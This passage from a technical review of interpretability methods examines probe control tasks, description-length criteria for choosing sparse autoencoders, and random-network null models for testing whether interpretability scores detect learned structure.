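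The probes were trained on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 0.1 points higher on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting by switching off random units during training, didn't improve selectivity.

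These scores came from sentences outside the training set. A memorised tag carries over to new sentences because the same words recur, so an ordinary held-out test can't detect this kind of memorising.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to identify rather than from representing grammar better.

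A year later, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with code length. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the tags. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, including the bits needed to convey the probe. They measured it with two codes. The online code is prequential coding applied to the tags. The variational code counts the bits for the probe's weights directly, with fewer bits for weights that can be imprecise. The table gives results for the variational code, with a probe that starts with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

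| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but their code was over 60% longer because the probe needed many more bits to memorise them. Training with the variational code also removes units that save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. At layer 1, 55 and 35 units remained at the inputs to the probe's last two layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

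However, MDL alone would not have ruled out the random tags. Even at layer 1, their code was about 11 times shorter than one that gives every tag the same length. Hewitt and Liang's method assigns the tags at random but then keeps them fixed, much like the frequencies that one training run happens to produce. Only the comparison with the real tags shows how little the activations help with the random ones.

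Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them. On part-of-speech tagging with a larger dataset, layer 1 of the random version reached 95.7% accuracy, close to the trained network's 97.8%. The online codes were further apart, at 294 kilobits for the random version and 192 for the trained one. The online code for the embeddings alone was 462 kilobits, so even random layers gave the probe useful information about the surrounding words. The variational and online codes sometimes ranked the two networks differently. In a task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

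Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries a language model through a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so it seemed to be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't contain information about random labels and any success must therefore come from the probe. But a random tag depends only on which word is present, and activations do carry that information. Low selectivity can therefore reflect how easily the activations identify words as well as how much the probe can memorise.

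Control tasks were still in use in 2026, often in a different form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This control is easier to beat than one that assigns each word a random tag, because the probe has no fixed rule to memorise when the labels are shuffled.

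*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The paper tests for this with two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so position alone can't account for their scores.

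## Does description length choose better sparse autoencoders?

L0 doesn't account for dictionary size, so enlarging a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary can usually lower its L0 at the same reconstruction error. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing SAEs by description length instead.

### The SAE as a message

Suppose a sender wants a receiver to reconstruct a network's activations to within a tolerance ε. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder, its dictionary of directions, once. For each activation, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions. The description length is the total number of bits in the decoder and the latents. Among the SAEs whose error is below ε, the rule picks the one with the shortest description.

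This resembles a two-part code, with the decoder as the model and the latents as the data given the model, but the sender never transmits the residual. Ayonrinde and colleagues also assume that there is enough data to ignore the bits needed to send the decoder once.

Brevity can't be the only criterion. Over a billion tokens, the text (about 15.6 bits per token) and GPT-2's own weights (about 2 more) describe its activations exactly, in far fewer bits than an SAE normally needs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity:

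e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here e(z) is the explanation of a set of active latents. We should be able to understand each latent separately, then understand any combination by combining their explanations. With 25,000 latents there are about 312 million pairs, so nobody could learn how each latent changes the meaning of every other. An ordinary SAE decoder meets this requirement because each latent adds its own vector to the output. The network's weights don't meet it, so this requirement, rather than the code length, rules out a copy of the network.

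The requirement also means that we have to code each latent separately and add up the bits, so the code can't take advantage of correlations between them.

### Three codes for GPT-2

If we don't know how often each latent is active, a simple upper bound on the bits per token is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits used to state a latent's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to pick it out from a dictionary of D latents. For an open-source SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. The bound is a little high because it records the 65 latents in a particular order. Sending them as an unordered set would save about 300 bits.

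Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this SAE with two extremes. The first sends the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, which takes 5,376 bits. The second is a lookup table with one latent for every activation that a 128-token sequence could produce. Its L0 is 1 and its dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, so picking one out takes 1,999 bits. The published total for the table is 13,993 bits, the longest description of the three.

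That total is wrong. Their formula adds B to log₂ D, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, but they multiplied 1,999 by 7, as they confirm in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*. The corrected table is much shorter than the dense activations and reproduces every activation exactly, while the SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained.

The table also doesn't need nearly that many entries. It needs at most a billion entries to describe a billion tokens, and picking one of a billion takes 30 bits. By this formula, a lookup table that explains nothing gives a code about 47 times shorter than the SAE's.

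### Charging for what the message leaves out

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a lossy SAE with two lossless codes is slightly unfair. They don't publish an estimate of how much this matters, but their figures are enough to make a rough one.

Suppose the sender also transmits the residual, to the same precision as the dense activations. The residual has 7% of the variance, so each of its 768 numbers takes ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, fewer bits than the 7 used for each number in the original activation. The residual therefore takes 768 × (7 − 1.92), or about 3,900 bits. With the residual included, the SAE's total is about 5,307 bits per token, just over 1% less than the 5,376 needed to send the activations directly.

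This estimate assumes that the SAE explains the same share of variance in every direction. If it mostly captures the few directions with the most variance, the residual takes more bits and the saving could disappear. Sending the latents as an unordered set would raise the saving to about 7%.

We can also add the cost of the dictionary, again at 7 bits per number, for a dataset of a billion tokens.

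| Bits per token | Latents or activations | Residual | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1,405 | 3,903 | 0.1 | 5,308 |
| Dense activations | 5,376 | 0 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | 30 | 0 | 5,376 | 5,406 |

We can safely ignore the dictionary for the SAE but not for the table, because the table's dictionary grows with the data and the number of bits it takes per token never falls. Minimum description length (MDL) normally uses ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, so a new latent takes about 11,500 bits to describe when n is a billion. To offset this, a latent active a thousand times has to save 11.5 bits each time. One active only once would have to save more than twice the bits needed to send that activation directly.

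*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a similar penalty to training, though for dictionaries in general and not for SAEs. It keeps the usual penalties on error and total strength, and adds a third equal to the sum of each dictionary entry's largest strength on any input. An entry that reaches a strength of 2 adds 2 to this third penalty whether it is active once or a million times, so rarely used entries are penalized more per use. The paper interprets the three penalties as the description lengths of the residual, the strengths and the dictionary, but they measure magnitudes, not bits.

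### The tolerance decides what is noise

The three totals are close because at 7-bit precision most of the bits describe fine detail that none of the codes compresses. Allowing some error removes that detail, but then we should allow the same error in every code. If the activations were normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, an ideal code with 7% error would take 1.92 × 768, or about 1,473 bits, for the dense activations, only 69 more than the SAE needs. Real activations have uneven variance and would need fewer. The SAE's apparent fourfold advantage comes mostly from allowing error in its code but not in the code for the dense activations.

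So the 3,900 bits of residual count as noise because the researcher chose a tolerance that allows the SAE to omit them, not because the code length identifies them as noise. A commenter on the forum post asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. The authors expected this to happen if every strength is stated to the same precision, but they hadn't rigorously tested it. If it does happen, which SAE is best depends on ε.

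Two SAEs can have almost the same L0, dictionary size and squared error, and still lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents of which about 31 were active at a time. One SAE in each pair minimised squared error as usual, while the other also had to preserve the predictions of linear probes refitted to its reconstructions. In three pairs, the squared errors differed by at most 0.31%, but the second SAE distorted the probes' predictions 10.6% to 11.4% less. It was clearly better for about two thirds of randomly chosen probe targets, but it did worse than the ordinary SAE on a test of whether GPT-2 could still identify which person a sentence refers to.

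### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their rule on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 and trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities to meet it. They rounded each latent's strength as coarsely as the tolerance allowed, to about 5 bits. They then added up the entropies of all the latents, where a latent's entropy is the average number of bits an ideal code needs to record its rounded strength.

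Description length was highest at the two extremes. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, most of the bits encoded how strongly each latent was active, and the latents were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering the whole image. In very wide SAEs with few active latents, most of the bits encoded which latents were active. These latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the researchers had to stop training early because the SAEs were overfitting to the training images. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents were longer strokes that several digits could share.

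This result is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits. But the evidence that they are more interpretable is a sample of latents for the reader to look at. The SAEs also worked on the images themselves, not on a network's activations. And MNIST has only 60,000 training images, too few to ignore the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 5 bits per number, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits to the description of each image, so counting these bits would favour a narrower SAE.

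### When two features become three

As a dictionary grows, a single latent often splits into several narrower ones. This feature splitting can be useful, as when a latent for mathematical terms divides into latents for particular branches of mathematics. It can also be wasteful, and Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a model in which dozens of latents represented the letter P in different contexts.

A toy model shows how L0 encourages waste. Features A and B are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each feature and use both when both are present. Or it can have three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for A with B. The reconstruction is the same, but the three-latent version never uses more than one latent at a time, so its average L0 is lower.

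To compare description lengths, we add up the entropy of each latent. A latent that is active with probability p takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. The unsplit version takes 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits, regardless of how often A and B occur together.

| Both present | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
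| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

When the features are independent, L0 favours splitting and description length doesn't. Both favour splitting when the features nearly always occur together, which seems right because the combination is then a real regularity in the data. But description length starts to favour splitting once the features occur together about 2.5% of the time, which is a correlation of only about 0.16. According to the forum post, the condition for favouring splitting is stricter if the dictionary has a fixed size, because a latent for the combination then takes the place of one for a new feature.

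The two versions contain the same information. If we could code the latents jointly, using the fact that only one of the three split latents is ever active at once, both versions would take 0.938 bits in the independent case. One version has a shorter description length only because independent additivity requires us to code each latent separately.

SAE training normally doesn't use L0 directly, but the usual substitutes have the same bias. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) argues that at equal reconstruction, penalties applied to each input separately favour both splitting and absorption, in which one latent takes over part of another's role. For example, two perpendicular latents with strengths 3 and 4 have a total strength of 7, but one latent pointing along their combined direction needs a strength of only 5. This replacement is exact only when the two strengths keep the same ratio. To counter this bias,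 the paper proposes a penalty that compares how latents are used across a batch of inputs.

### Short codes that mix concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study the same problem when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts. They use L0 as the rate and don't count the SAE's parameters. They also measure polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one latent. A latent scores 0 if it points along a single true concept and 0.5 if it points midway between two perpendicular ones.

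They prove that a stricter limit on mixing can never lower the smallest achievable L0 or error, and in their toy model it often raises one of them. For example, with three concepts and two latents, a joint latent for concepts i and j gives a lower error than a latent for j alone if and only if j occurs more often with i than without it. In such cases, the SAE with the best sparsity and error mixes concepts because of how the data is distributed, even if training works perfectly. The proof of this condition assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either fully present or absent, which may not hold for real activations.

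Mencattini and colleagues also use the tradeoff to test nine existing measures of SAE quality. They argue that a measure that tracks polysemanticity should show less mixing in SAEs with a higher L0 and a higher error. On one family of SAEs trained on Gemma, automatic interpretability contradicted this prediction in 89% of comparisons, while a random score would do so in half. The best measure, based on probes that use only a few latents, contradicted it in 35%. But the theorem applies only to the least mixed SAE possible within each limit. SAEs aren't trained to minimize mixing, so even a perfect measure could fail this test.

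### Fewer bits from hierarchy and from on-off latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest shortening the code by arranging latents in trees. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. A tree instead has a latent for animals and, below it, a latent for birds, which the sender transmits only when the animal latent is active. Suppose 10% of inputs involve animals and half of those are birds. The separate latents take 0.573 bits and the tree takes 0.569, although L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The tree always gives the shorter code, but for rare features like these it saves less than 1%.

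*Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of this kind into an SAE and compares it with the Matryoshka SAE, an earlier design with nested dictionaries. The tree SAE did better across dictionary sizes, especially small ones, on measures including splitting, absorption and automatic interpretability. None of these measures is a code length, so the comparison doesn't test whether trees save bits in practice.

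Another way to shorten the code is to stop transmitting strengths. If every latent is either on or off, B is zero and the 1,405 bits for GPT-2 fall to about 950. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* because many latents are easy to interpret only when strongly active, so the exact strengths might contain uninterpretable information. They worked mostly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.

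On average, the on-off latents were easier to interpret, but the network's predictions got worse when the reconstructions replaced its real activations. Some on-off latents were active extremely often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active, the ordinary version scored slightly higher for interpretability. They suggest that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents. The entropy formula makes this plausible, because an on-off latent carries the most information, 1 bit, when it is active half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it is active 1% of the time.

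### Latents with several dimensions

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. The network that adds modulo 113 places each number on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE whose latents are single directions with positive strengths has to cover the circle with many latents, each active for a narrow range of angles.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group directions into blocks. A block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block can produce any combination of its b directions. They compare the results with a code that charges for everything:

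bits per activation = log₂ C(G, k) + code + residual + dictionary/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G, and N is the number of activations over which the dictionary's bits are spread. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the values inside the active blocks, and the third is the number needed to encode the residual, both at a chosen tolerance. The dictionary term uses MDL's ½ log₂ N bits per parameter.

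Blocks save bits because choosing one block switches on several directions. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

To set the tolerance, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until its performance suffered. Removing 20% of the variance barely affected image classification or segmentation, but depth estimation got worse once more than about 10% was missing. The tolerance therefore depends on the task, but it is based on measured performance.

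At 20%, the main design gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, which beat single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity the researchers tried. A less constrained design did best with one to three directions, so in some settings an ordinary dictionary of single directions did as well as any. Description length changed little near the best block sizes, and the researchers tried only a few sizes, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. The average number of dimensions the blocks actually used levelled off at about three, even when each block had room for 16.

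In InceptionV1, an older vision model, researchers had found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at particular angles. SAE latents divided up the angles in the same way, but a single block covered the full circle. This shows how the choice of model class affects what looks like structure. With single directions, each range of angles looks like a separate feature, and the dictionary doesn't show that the ranges form a circle.

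### Are SAE explanations hard to vary?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability. One is the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary, so that we can't easily adjust it to fit whatever we observe. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log P(data | E) − k(E)

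where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation. They warn that SAE explanations may fail this test and be ad hoc. Some latents have little effect on the network's output, which makes them effectively free parameters, and researchers often add latents or allow more of them to be active without a clear justification.

Description length is said to solve three problems: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary width, and the lack of a unique explanation. The evidence for this is limited. The result on splitting comes from a toy model, and the preferred width depends on the tolerance. Description length also might not single out one explanation, because two SAEs trained from different seeds could share few latents and still have equally long codes.

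Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to make SAE explanations hard to vary. If we measure both terms in bits, their formula is the negative of the length of a two-part code. An explanation with the shortest possible code is therefore hard to vary by definition, but only as an explanation of the data that the code describes. A latent can save many bits in describing activations and still have no effect on what the network does. We could change that latent without making the SAE worse at explaining the network's behaviour.

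One way to deal with this is to set the tolerance on the network's prediction loss, measured with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. A latent that doesn't affect the predictions would then only add bits, so the shortest description would leave it out. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey's procedure allows this, but their MNIST experiment used reconstruction error.

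## Can common interpretability scores tell learned structure from chance?

We can test an interpretability score by applying it to a null model, which is a comparison case built to lack the structure that an explanation claims, such as a network with random weights. If explanations of the null model score as well as explanations of the real network, a high score is not evidence of that structure.

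*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous null model in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the emotional content, because the standard analysis of the time tested many spots without correcting for their number.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

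Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, they used the trained network and three random versions of it. The first had the weights from before training began. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix. The third was made the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

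They also ran a control in which the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

In this version of automatic interpretability, a language model judged from a latent's description whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that automatic interpretability separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

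Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with very small dictionaries and only four active latents. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but the interpretability scores hardly changed.

A different measure did distinguish the trained network from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activation across distinct tokens. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

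For example, one latent in an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. That latent is easy to describe and predict, so it can get a high interpretability score, even though responding to a word this way requires no knowledge of what it means.

The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, and the descriptions failed to predict their activations. Only the trained network had a group of latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. These latents were active on many different tokens that one description could cover, but an average over all latents hides them.

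### What a random network passes on

The SAEs may have found real structure in the random networks' activations, because text has structure of its own and a random network doesn't destroy it.

Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives

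Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The result is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths z, but the directions change from D to WD. An SAE that recovers z from a random layer has therefore described that layer's activations correctly.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network with such a function, the outputs were sparser than the inputs. The increase in sparsity was nearly as large for structureless Gaussian inputs, so random networks may create some of the sparse structure as well as preserve it. The study does not establish whether creation or preservation matters more in transformers.

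Earlier work found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because a rare word usually has a meaning of its own, so a latent for that word already looks like a concept. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear as a rare item in the input.

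The reply succeeds if the claim is only that certain features are present in the activations. But most researchers want to know what the network has learned to compute, and a score for that should give credit only for structure beyond what the inputs already contain. Judging SAEs by description length would not solve this problem, because sparse structure inherited from the text also shortens the code for a random network's activations.

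### Measuring from the random network upwards

Probes have the same problem, and the appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a remedy. It applies the same probe to the trained network and to B random versions, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty versions are enough to get below 0.05.

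The first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the average activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly reinitialised copies of the model. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so the average over a review contains much information about which words it used, which is often enough to judge its tone.

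In the second task, tagging parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words alone.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the random copies' standard deviation. So the network does build up some knowledge of geography after the embeddings, but most of the probe's success doesn't depend on it.

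Each null model removes something different, so a claim can pass one test and fail another. Randomising every weight except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. Randomising the embeddings too removes their learned structure. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe beats chance.

Subtracting the random network's score can also miss learned structure. In the SAE experiments, the trained and random networks had similar average interpretability scores but different kinds of latent, so the difference in scores was close to zero even though the trained network contained abstract latents that the random ones lacked. The comparison works only if the score responds to the structure that training adds.

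### Scores that do separate the two

Some existing scores are better at telling learned structure from chance. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues compared the final Pythia-1B network with the same network before training, when its weights were random, using SAEs of about 16,000 latents on layer 10.

Sparse probing clearly separated the trained network from the random one. This method selects the few latents that differ most between two groups of texts, such as biographies of nurses and other biographies, then measures how well a classifier can use those latents to tell the groups apart. The SAEs on the random network did about as well as the network's individual activations, or worse. Automatic interpretability scores were again only slightly higher for the trained network.

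The trained network also scored higher on spurious correlation removal. In this test, a classifier learns to recognise professions from biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. Researchers then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much accuracy the classifier regains on unbiased data. The random network scored higher on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, in which researchers delete the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class loses accuracy.

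Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that reversal, because classifiers on the random network start from a lower accuracy. The favourable results call for the same caution, because a classifier given all the activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. Part of the gap in sparse probing may therefore come from the activations themselves, so the gap is better evidence that the network learned something than that the SAE found it.

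Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, later cast doubt on two of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, then compared each benchmark score with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE by copying in the true features.

| Score | Correlation with true quality |
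|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.60 |

The sparse probing figures are for single features that the SAEs had room to learn. For features the SAEs had no room to learn, a good score should show no relationship, and the correlations were 0.01 and 0.23. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but it still ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In tests on a real language model where researchers deleted 500 latents, both of the less reliable scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

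Sparse probing thus has the best support of the scores that separated trained from random networks. However, it reaches a ceiling with 16 latents, where nearly every SAE in Chanin's test identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average match between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This part of the audit did not cover automatic interpretability, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

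### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues instead asked whether the SAE itself has learned anything. They began with artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched those of the data.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while the fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves less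 room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is partly because the most common 8% of features make up, by a rough calculation, about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those alone.

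The equal-frequency result needs another explanation, which counting bits provides. There are about 2^172 ways to choose 20 latents out of 3,200, so the choice can carry 172 bits, or 1.72 bits per dimension. By the rate-distortion formula for normally distributed data, an ideal code of that length could explain about 91% of the variance of data with no sparse structure. The latents' strengths carry further bits, so 67% is unremarkable with this many latents to choose from.

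An SAE's explained variance is a poor guide to whether it has found the right features, but it may still be useful for comparing SAEs on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on the artificial benchmark that Chanin used, where features form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the architectures ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovered features, with TopK first.

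### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built null models by freezing parts of the SAE at random values. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a frozen random encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each latent, and could learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

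The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing uses one latent per concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. Its score is the average of how often the network then places Paris in Japan and how often other facts about Paris stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
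|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers of two language models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAEs match the trained ones, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but these figures come from two different frozen SAEs, neither of which does well on both.

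The frozen SAEs also aren't entirely random. Probing scores depend only on how active each latent is, which the encoder determines, and the SAE with random directions had a fully trained encoder. Its score of 0.69 therefore shows that probing doesn't measure the directions, rather than that chance alone can score well. The SAE with a random encoder is a better null model for probing, and it scored 0.64. Automatic interpretability also depends only on activity. The closest frozen SAEs came within a few hundredths of the trained score of 0.90, but only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was random.

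The version with directions near their random start can also learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any permitted direction matching a given feature is about 1 in 10^315, but a latent doesn't need an exact match. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, typically with a similarity of about 0.02. Turning it towards the feature until its similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8 raises its similarity to the feature to 0.6. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31. Editing still scored 0.68 under that limit, but 0.55 when the directions couldn't move at all.

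One accidental result undermines the editing score more than any of the planned comparisons. On Llama 3 8B, an SAE with random directions failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing. But it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because an edit with no effect scores 0 for changing the target fact and nearly 1 for leaving other facts alone, which averages to about 0.5. Without a null model, a reader might mistake 0.485 for partial success.

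These experiments show that a high score isn't enough to establish that an SAE's features reflect learned structure, but they don't show that trained and random SAEs are equivalent. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a judgment on SAEs themselves.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A similar problem arises when researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this, they need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then use activation patching to swap the value of one variable between two runs, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

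These swaps are a stricter test than deleting everything outside a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The network still works if we delete either node, so "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" both look like perfect explanations. But if the input is 0 and we set one node to 1, the output changes to 1, which an explanation that mentions only the other node fails to predict. Only the explanation that includes both nodes passes the swap test.

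The test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to a network, even a network with random weights. Roughly, if a network gives every input different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and supply whatever value the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, much as a large probe can learn a task itself.

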